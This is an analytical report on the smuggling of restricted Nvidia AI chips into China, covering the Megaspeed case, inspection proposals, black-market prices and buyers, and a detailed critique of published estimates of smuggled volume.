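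A site visit contributed to Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports Huang's account that Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let Nvidia's staff inspect certain boxes. Refusing access was reason enough to stop selling, so the inspectors didn't have to prove diversion. Government pressure probably mattered too. US authorities had asked Nvidia for Megaspeed records in late 2024 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, 2026), and BIS sent a much broader request in May 2025. Nvidia imposed the ban the following month, although Huang dated it to July.

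The ban did not end deliveries. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia's statements are hard to reconcile. It says the ban was in force throughout and that the Commerce Department had allowed it to send only parts and replacements, but in November it told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. The new chips may have come from server builders and resellers, which hold their own stock.

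An Entity List entry is harder to get around because it binds every American seller. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS listed Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand only in November 2026, about eighteen months after its broad request for records. Part of the delay may have been political. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's investigation stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened.

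### Proposals for better inspections

Avellar and Grunewald wrote their proposals with the replica servers in mind. Inspectors would receive the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them at the door. They would examine stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works. They would use serial numbers only as a first screen, then confirm the identity of a powered-on chip by attestation, a cryptographic proof made with a secret key inside the chip. A replica has no such key, and a genuine chip borrowed from another site would have the wrong one.

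A small random sample would have been enough to expose a warehouse full of replica servers, provided that the host did not choose which boxes to open. If a share *f* of the servers are replicas and an inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one replica is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Ten picks find one 99.9 percent of the time when half the servers are replicas, but the inspector needs about 59 picks for a 95 percent chance when only 5 percent are.

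Attestation doesn't work on a server that is still in its box. The owner can explain, perhaps truthfully, that the server isn't installed because the data center isn't ready, and a warehouse may lack the power and cooling to run even a few machines. Inspectors also need a list of what should be there. BIS has records of cumulative shipments but not of current inventories, and its general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. Even without a list, inspectors can notice that a building is too small for the chips its owner bought, which is presumably why Company-1 needed false leases.

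Video inspection would cost less than a visit. In one version, fixed cameras send encrypted live video, each within view of another camera so that tampering is visible. In another, staff carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor tells them which racks to open. Avellar and Grunewald rate both as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now generate a false video feed in real time. Unpredictable instructions make a feed harder to fake, but they do not help against replicas, which look real on camera, unless the auditor also has the staff start the machines and request an attestation.

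BIS has few officers in Asia to carry out inspections. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say this would not fully close the gap. They suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors to do some of the work, but no such system exists yet. If the seller's staff could still choose among accredited auditors, they could hire another "friendly" one, so BIS would do better to assign the auditors itself.

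The paper describes on-site inspection as labor-intensive and recommends it only for high-risk exports and cases where other checks find something odd. Remote location checks, which measure how long a chip takes to return an authenticated reply, could identify such cases. The paper estimates that these checks would cost under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers.

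Treaty inspectors could use the same methods, but they would face a problem the International Atomic Energy Agency had in Iraq. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, its inspectors focused on individual facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear-weapons program. An inspector who found replicas in a declared data center would know that real servers were missing, but would still have to find where they were running.

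## Who buys smuggled chips in China, and at what price

Once a smuggled server reaches Shenzhen, almost anyone can buy it. The trade is legal inside China as long as dealers pay the usual taxes, so journalists and researchers have been able to count advertisements, question sellers and read some contracts. They have weaker evidence about companies that import chips for their own use, which have no reason to advertise.

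### Dealers and their stock

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors openly offered restricted Nvidia chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, many promised delivery within weeks, and some offered eight-chip servers for $300,000. The newspaper checked its findings against customs filings, transaction records, photographs and the accounts of Chinese buyers. One courier, a 26-year-old student, flew in from Singapore with six modules in his luggage and declared them at $100 each.

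The New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later and spoke to 11, so the two newspapers probably met many of the same dealers. Several traders said customers often ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports that one trader showed reporters evidence of a single shipment of more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong to the mainland.

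Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. These figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable. 1,200 chips would fill 150 servers, which is a lot for a small dealer to keep in stock. Some sellers probably listed chips they could order rather than chips they had, and several may have listed the same machines.

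In July 2025, the Financial Times published better evidence, drawn from sales contracts and company filings as well as interviews. It estimated that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. One company, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming a little over half were B200s. Some of these chips may have been in the servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

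### Prices and the premium over the US price

Chinese buyers usually pay more than American ones, but the premium has varied widely. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* cites the Financial Times's mid-2025 price for a server with eight B200s. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, tracked the price of the newer B300 server from late 2025 to April 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) gives a June figure. The latest price comes from Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

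| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Premium over US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) | about 50% | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 | about 4 million yuan | about 15% | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 | about 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about 85% | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan | at least 110% | Tom's Hardware |
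| November 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4 million | 400 to 500% | Ferreira |

The November figure is the top of a range of asking prices, so it is not strictly comparable to the others. Even without it, the premium grew several times over in half a year. The US price rose only from about $500,000 to $550,000 between late 2025 and April, so worldwide demand can't explain most of the increase in China. The four industry sources who spoke to Reuters blamed a crackdown on smuggling and said supply became scarce after Supermicro's co-founder was charged in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations.

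Chinese demand was growing too. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen reported that use of their models rose as much as six- or sevenfold in the two or three months after December. The price alone therefore doesn't show whether smuggling fell, or by how much, though the sellers' complaints about supply suggest it fell.

A covert program that wanted 10,000 B300s would have to buy 1,250 servers, which would cost about $1.3 billion at the April price or $4.3 billion at the top November price. A large state could afford either, but it might have more trouble finding that many servers for sale.

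### Repairs and support

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. It cannot legally do so for restricted chips in China, and it calls building data centers from smuggled products a "dead-end".

Chinese repair firms offer a partial substitute. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, describes around a dozen that specialize in this work. One in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a test room for 256 servers. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, at a time when an H100 cost $45,000 to $53,000 on the black market, according to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. A second firm says it can repair 200 chips a month, charging about a tenth of each chip's original price. GamersNexus'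 *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) also features repairers who salvage components from dead circuit boards.

Industry sources told Reuters that a chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, the two Shenzhen firms could maintain roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips, if their capacity claims are right. Not all of their customers have smuggled hardware, since the A100 was sold in China for more than two years before the ban. The firms mostly fix H100s and A100s, and there is little evidence yet on how well anyone in China can repair the newer Blackwell chips.

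Less is known about software for smuggled chips. Nvidia says that using restricted products without approved software and technical support is a "nonstarter". But Chinese developers want Nvidia's chips partly because they already use CUDA, its programming platform, and they would be unlikely to pay a premium for smuggled chips that could not run it. The lack of support probably means more engineering work and somewhat lower reliability.

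### Data-center suppliers and AI companies

Many of the chips go to companies that rent them out. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) summarizes the Financial Times's finding that distributors began selling B200s in May 2025 to suppliers of data centers that serve Chinese AI groups. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies keep Nvidia hardware off their books because they fear US sanctions. In April 2026 they could rent a B300 server for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. An owner who had paid 7 million yuan for the server would need about 37 months at that rent to recover the purchase price, before paying for electricity or repairs.

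A smuggler who sells to a data-center supplier may not know whose models will run on the machines, so his arrest would not necessarily lead investigators to the developer. Other buyers are companies with no obvious connection to AI. For example, the customer for the 2,400 H100s described earlier made electrical appliances.

The best-known alleged user is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) cites six people with knowledge of the matter, who said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Servers containing the chips reportedly went first to data centers in countries that could legally buy them, then smugglers took them apart and imported the pieces into China. The smugglers reportedly chose eight-chip servers, which The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using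 thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes as easier to move and maintain than larger systems.

Nvidia called the story "far-fetched" and said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom data centers", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Reports of an Elaborate Chinese GPU Smuggling Operation Are Far-Fetched*. In a February 2026 Reuters story carried by Arab News, however, a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. The two accounts support each other only if the official had separate information, which nobody outside the government can check.

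### Universities, state bodies and the military

The evidence on public buyers is stronger because Chinese institutions publish tenders and contract awards. Tom's Hardware's *Despite sanctions Chinese military universities and government bodies procure Nvidia GPUs* reports that Tsinghua University bought about 80 A100s after the 2022 ban, and that the Harbin Institute of Technology, itself under US export restrictions, bought six to train a language model. Most of the tenders made payment conditional on delivery and installation, so a buyer who paid had probably received the chips, but a tender alone doesn't prove that anyone paid.

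Later searches covered far more documents. C4ADS (2024), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for the New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Some were on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernization. The newspaper linked purchases by such buyers to research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, used more than 3,800 military and government records to trace a network of 374 companies. Military buyers increasingly relied on intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing. Their paperwork often described servers as "domestic" when the accelerators inside were American. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did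 not cut off the military's access.

In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported a case involving much newer chips. A telecom operator's network can include customers' machines, so the discovery alone does not show that the Chinese state bought the chips. Nvidia dismissed chip smuggling as "a drop in the bucket".

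### The three pathways in *Covert Compute*

*Covert Compute*, a later report by C4ADS (September 2026), draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registries to describe three ways restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users.

First, universities and research institutes buy chips directly. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, often inside large orders for many other products. A research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology bought four A100s for a "communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded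 the contract. Some of the defense industry links that C4ADS identifies are indirect. For example, one university had once supplied an institute that belongs to a state shipbuilder.

Trade data show a second route to Hong Kong and mainland China, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS identified 50 such shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of one eight-chip server, so most were small.

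The third pathway is opaque corporate ownership. C4ADS examined Megaspeed and found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The finding is relevant to who controlled the company's imports, but it does not show that any particular chip crossed the border.

The first two pathways total about $15 million, while the Financial Times found over $1 billion worth of chips in three months. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Its records are much more useful for identifying buyers and routes than for estimating volume. The small purchases by universities are the best documented, while the reports of thousands of chips at a single AI company depend on anonymous sources.

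### How demand responds to legal supply

The H20 ban in April 2025 removed the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy legally, and demand for smuggled B200s jumped. The market quieted in July, after Nvidia said H20 licenses were coming. This fits the idea that legal chips reduce smuggling, but Nvidia had also only begun shipping B200s in large quantities that year, so smugglers would have had more to sell in May even without a ban.

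The H20 was also a poor substitute for smuggled chips. In July 2025, an H20 server was expected to cost more than 1 million yuan and a B200 server more than 3 million. Eight H20s provide about 1.2 H100e and eight B200s about 20, so the legal chip cost more than five times as much per unit of computing power. The H20 compares better for running trained models, but a company that wanted to train a large model still had a strong reason to buy from a smuggler.

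China then limited H20 imports itself. That should have helped the black market recover, but Epoch AI considers it unclear whether the market did. B300 servers sold at a premium of only about 15 percent late that year, which suggests that smuggled chips were plentiful.

The H200 rule of January 2026 helped less than it could have, even though the H200 is a far stronger chip, because Chinese customs received instructions to block it. The black market tightened while legal shipments were held up, and Pan and colleagues cite the uncertainty over H200 exports as one cause of the rise in B300 prices. Buyers also turned to older hardware, and the price of A100 servers rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, could not yet make enough of its new 950PR chip to meet demand. The roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received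 in August did not bring prices back down.

Rental restrictions have since changed supply outside China. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s within days of the November rule on remote access. The chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Asian operators were looking for American tenants and rental prices in Asia dipped, while dealers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a server. The wide gap between these markets gives smugglers a strong incentive to buy the unwanted machines. One Shenzhen vendor said he also had Russian and Iranian customers.

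## How many chips were smuggled: the estimates and their methods

There is no public count of the AI chips smuggled into China, so analysts extrapolate from known cases. Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates a total of about 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) through the end of 2025. Both used Monte Carlo simulation, in which they gave each uncertain input a range and repeatedly calculated the total using values drawn at random from those ranges. Each estimate is the median of the results. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results, runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

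### Multiplying dealers by sales

Grunewald and Fist modeled two routes into China. On the dealer route, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers abroad, and dealers in China sell them on:

chips per year = dealers × chips per dealer per month × 12

For the number of dealers they started from the Wall Street Journal's count of roughly 70, which matched their own searches. Some dealers may run several storefronts, and the largest may not advertise at all. Grunewald and Fist therefore thought the true number could be half or double, and used a range of 38 to 150. For sales they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The two extremes are:

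- Low: 38 × 17 × 12 ≈ 7,800 chips
- High: 150 × 1,000 × 12 = 1.8 million chips

The lowest and highest estimates each require both the number of dealers and the sales per dealer to be at an extreme, so a middle estimate is more informative. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high ends, is a sensible midpoint for ranges this wide. It gives about 75 dealers selling 130 chips a month each, or 117,000 chips a year.

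The range for sales per dealer matters much more than the dealer count, because its top is 59 times its bottom. News reports implied that the average dealer sold about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, and Grunewald and Fist used that average as the bottom of their range. They set the top much higher because reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some dealers who regularly took orders for hundreds. But they acknowledge that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders. If the average dealer sold 200 chips a year, 75 dealers would have sold 15,000. The formula also counts a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another.

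On the cloud route, a real cloud company in Southeast Asia buys directly from server builders and sends part of its stock to China:

chips per year = front companies × chips each one buys × share diverted

Grunewald and Fist counted about ten mid-sized cloud providers in each of four countries and assumed that at most a quarter of them were smuggling, so they estimated one to ten fronts. Each front would buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, since larger orders tend to make the news. It would have to keep some machines running, because a data center with low power use and no maintenance requests looks suspicious, so they set the share of chips diverted at 40 to 99 percent.

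- Low: 1 × 10,000 × 0.40 = 4,000 chips
- High: 10 × 100,000 × 0.99 = 990,000 chips

They gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the dealer route on a large scale in 2024, and a 20 percent chance that they used both. They assigned the last 5 percent to the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which they modeled as noise. The result is the median of about 140,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. In 2023 the same two researchers had given only even odds that the 2024 figure would exceed 12,500.

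The cloud route contributes little to this result. If both inputs to the dealer route follow lognormal distributions, which are skewed toward high values, that route alone has a 90 percent interval of about 19,000 to 750,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist chose the weights to reflect press coverage, which in 2024 was mostly about dealers. The largest cases to emerge since, Megaspeed and Supermicro's customer Company-1, look more like the cloud route, so Grunewald and Fist probably gave that route too little weight. But they also say they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

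### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI made two separate estimates, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains (diversion) and the other on chips on sale in China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate begins with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

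| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming | about 15,600 | about 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | about 13,000 | about 12,700 |
| Total as published | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The entries are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90 percent of the computing capacity. The smaller cases include Hao Global, for which Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips believed to have reached China, and the order for 2,400 H100s described earlier.

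Several of the chip counts are estimates based on dollar values. For Supermicro, Epoch AI converts $2.5 billion to 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 each, and assumes that half were B200s. The Aperia and Li Ming entries add up to $390 million, so they appear to refer to the Singapore fraud case. Epoch AI's figures for those entries work out to 15,600 chips at $25,000 each. At the $33,000 to $35,000 per chip in the American purchase orders, the same money would buy 11,000 to 12,000 chips.

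To get from known cases to all smuggling, one divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators or journalists ever find out about. If they find a quarter, the total is four times what they found. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives 1.1 million H100e, but Epoch AI's median for diversion is only about 530,000, because it first discounts the allegations:

- It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers reached China. The indictment says "most" of the servers that Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there, but explicitly places only $510 million worth in the country.
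- For Megaspeed it assumes anything from zero to 50,000 chips.
- It then reduces the whole list for false or exaggerated reports, with a median accuracy of 80 percent and a range of 61 to 94 percent.

The midpoints of these ranges give a rough version of the calculation. The Supermicro estimate falls to about 106,000 H100e and the Megaspeed estimate to about 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. Multiplying the sum by 0.8 gives 153,000 H100e.

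| Detection rate | All allegations ÷ rate | Discounted allegations ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The discounts account for most of the gap between 1.1 million and 530,000. The rest probably comes from using midpoints, which only approximate the distributions. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is close to the discounted results at detection rates of 80 and 10 percent, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

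Epoch AI gives two different ranges for the share of smuggling that has come to light. Its main text has a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent and a median of 25 percent, while note 5 has 10 to 60 percent and a median of 24.5 percent. The note's figures are consistent with each other, since 24.5 is the geometric mean of 10 and 60. But the published interval for diversion is slightly wider than the note's range would suggest, so it is unclear which range the simulation used. The choice barely affects the median estimate of diversion, but it matters for the lower end, because a rate of 80 percent would mean that most smuggling has already come to light.

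### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured a detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on figures for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent) to choose its rate. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover past deals. The Hao Global and Supermicro cases support this, since investigators could trace old payments and messages. The argument is weaker for schemes that stay entirely in Asia.

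Tax authorities can also audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much evasion their ordinary work misses. Chip investigators lack an equivalent, which would be to choose exported servers at random and find out where they are now. A detection rate measured this way would be far more useful than one taken from another crime.

A single rate also doesn't account for how recently the smuggling took place. Investigators had much less time to uncover shipments from 2025 than from 2024 before Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Earthmade's estimated 6,000 to 9,000 chips, which came to light only in October 2026, would add 20 to 30 percent to the list's total excluding the two largest cases.

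Larger schemes are probably also easier to detect. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the undiscounted Supermicro entry implies about 420,000 more undetected H100e, equivalent to three more schemes of the same size. Smugglers may well have run others, but a $2.5 billion scheme is harder to hide than a few dozen chips in a warehouse. If investigators find a larger share of the big schemes, dividing their chip counts by the average rate makes the total too high.

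### The resale estimate and the blend

For its resale estimate, Epoch AI reused Grunewald and Fist's formula and most of their numbers. It kept their range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. It again assumed that each dealer sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months of the H20 ban, it also allowed for rare dealers as large as Gate of the Era, selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year.

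Epoch AI changed how the model varies sales between dealers. Grunewald and Fist drew one average for the whole market, so a high draw made every dealer large at once and produced a very wide range of totals. Drawing each dealer's sales separately would make the range too narrow, because large and small dealers would offset each other. Epoch AI combined the two approaches, giving all dealers a shared market trend and each dealer some variation of its own.

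Some buyers import smuggled chips themselves instead of using a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips go through dealers and brokers, with a range of 57 to 96 percent, so 100,000 chips sold by dealers would mean about 122,000 in total. It supports the high share by arguing that the Chinese market is open and that the known diversion cases all involved middlemen. But a company that quietly imports its own chips is much less likely to become a known case. At the low end of the range, 57 percent, the same 100,000 chips would mean about 175,000 in total.

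The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined it with the diversion estimate of 530,000, giving diversion more weight because indictments provide specific quantities. The published combined figure is 660,000, although a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000.

Averaging the individual draws raised Epoch AI's blended median because both estimates are skewed toward high values. Suppose two estimates each have three equally likely results, 1, 2 and 9. The median of each is 2. Averaging every possible pair gives nine results with a median of 5, because any pair that includes a 9 has a high average. The effect on Epoch AI's blended median is milder.

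Averaging also narrows the interval, because an unusually high draw from one estimate is rarely paired with an equally high draw from the other. That is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. Five of the press cases, all small, are on both lists, and any exaggeration of the trade by reporters would have raised both estimates. If the two always erred in the same direction, a blend with 60 percent of the weight on diversion would have a median of about 600,000 and an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably partly related, so Epoch AI's interval looks too narrow.

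### A third estimate with the same starting point

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, estimates that smugglers had brought in 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. For 2024, Zakaria used Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would mostly have chosen H100s and H200s. For 2025, he ran his own simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. The median had been 240,000 before the charges in the Supermicro case led him to raise the lower bound, which increased the year's estimate by 30 percent.

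The 90 percent interval of 193,500 to 1.345 million H100e comes from adding the lower bounds for 2024 and 2025 to get the lower figure and the upper bounds to get the higher one. This makes the interval too wide unless the errors for the two years go in the same direction.

Epoch AI compared the estimates, converting Grunewald and Fist's chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) with their own assumptions about chip types. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

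| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), Grunewald and Fist | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), Grunewald and Fist | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

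Epoch AI's chip counts are 24 to 30 percent higher than the other estimates, and its H100-equivalent (H100e) figures are about 54 percent higher. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were powerful models. For 2024, it assumes about 83 percent were H100s or H200s, while Grunewald and Fist assumed about 67 percent, with a larger share of A100s. For 2025, it assumes roughly half were from the Blackwell generation, which fits both the Financial Times's reporting and the Supermicro indictment.

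The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks because all of them depend partly on a newspaper's count of about 70 dealers in July 2024. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses their ranges for dealers and sales. Only Epoch AI's diversion estimate is mostly separate from that count, and it depends on two disputed cases and a borrowed detection rate.

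### Why the shares of China's computing capacity differ

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 percent (range 1 to 40 percent) of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6 percent (range 1 to 30 percent) of the capacity it acquired for running trained models. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The two sets of figures cover different periods, and by Epoch AI's count, smugglers brought in three times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024, largely because the chips were more powerful.

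Grunewald and Fist also assumed a much larger supply of Chinese chips, based on reports that TSMC had made 2 to 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two of these, and about a quarter of the chips fail in packaging, which leaves 750,000 to 1.125 million working chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, these equal about 580,000 to 860,000 H100e. ChinaTalk counts only about 700,000 H100e for all the Huawei chips that China has acquired since the start of 2024. Grunewald and Fist may therefore have counted two years of Huawei chips as one year's supply, which would make their estimate of the smuggled share too low.

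Epoch AI's estimate of a third is consistent with ChinaTalk's other totals, which are about 460,000 H100e for legal imports and about 904,000 for Chinese production. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e gives about 2 million, 33 percent of it smuggled. This check is only partly independent because ChinaTalk took many of these figures from Epoch AI.

Smuggled chips make up a smaller share if the total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) and all sources together 2.8 million, of which its smuggling estimate is 16 percent. ChinaTalk separately estimated the total from the computing capacity Chinese models need, and again got about 2.8 million. The match supports the total but is weak evidence for the smuggling estimate, because an error in the figure for rented chips could easily offset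 one in the figure for smuggled chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together are probably almost half of China's AI computing capacity.

### Unproved allegations and possible double counting

Courts have confirmed very little of the volume on Epoch AI's list. Guilty pleas in the Hao Global and Janford cases cover about 1,900 H100e, less than 1 percent of the total. Sun's plea in the Supermicro case does not establish how many servers reached China.

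A much stricter count, including only the $510 million worth of Supermicro servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China and none of Megaspeed's chips, would shrink the list from 282,000 to about 59,000 H100e. With the 80 percent accuracy discount and a detection rate of 25 percent, the total would be around 190,000. That is probably too low because, according to the indictment, most of Company-1's servers went to China. Still, the drop shows how much of the estimate depends on two cases that no court has decided.

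Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but its own estimates imply less certainty. The chance of a total below 300,000 is about 20 percent under the diversion estimate, if that estimate is roughly lognormal, and about 6 percent under the blended estimate.

A further problem is that the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2026 indictment connects the two largest entries by linking the Supermicro defendants to Megaspeed. In April, Epoch AI noted that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different companies and that Megaspeed's suppliers were reportedly Nvidia and another server builder, Aivres. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) still puts the whole scheme at around $2.5 billion, so the new allegations may describe who wanted some of the servers already counted.

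Epoch AI counted chips twice only if Megaspeed imported some of the servers that Company-1 bought for Megaspeed's customers. Epoch AI's Megaspeed entry is the gap, described earlier, between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count. Servers that Company-1 shipped to China through Taiwan would not normally be among those imports.

In the worst case, all 50,000 Megaspeed chips are also counted in the Supermicro entry. Removing the duplicates would cut the list from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. In the rough calculation above, with discounts and a 25 percent detection rate, the total would fall from about 610,000 to 435,000. The blended estimate would fall less, because double counting between these cases doesn't affect the resale estimate. The true overlap is probably much smaller, because the suppliers differ.

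The list may also miss some chips described in the indictment. Liaw allegedly asked for more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. If suppliers delivered them, and they were not part of the $2.5 billion, they would add at least 8,000 chips.

The Financial Times's $1 billion in sales may also include servers from the Supermicro scheme, but this overlap would not cause double counting. Epoch AI uses the sales for its resale estimate and the indictment for its diversion estimate, and each is a separate estimate of the whole trade.

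### Newer evidence and Nvidia's objections

Customs data provide a check that doesn't require a dealer count or a detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers would produce such a gap if they told Malaysian customs that the goods were going somewhere other than China, but told Chinese customs that they came from Malaysia.

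The $3.2 billion difference would equal about 100,000 chips at $31,000 each, or about 50,000 at mid-2025 black-market prices. That is roughly a tenth to a fifth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for both years, which is plausible for one route among several. But such gaps also arise without smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent first, so a server sold legally through Hong Kong could appear only in China's figures. The data may also include ordinary servers without AI chips.

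SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has a much higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to up to 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10 kilowatts, and at that rate the total would be about 1.2 million chips. Newer chips use more power, so a stock with many of them would contain fewer chips but more computing capacity.

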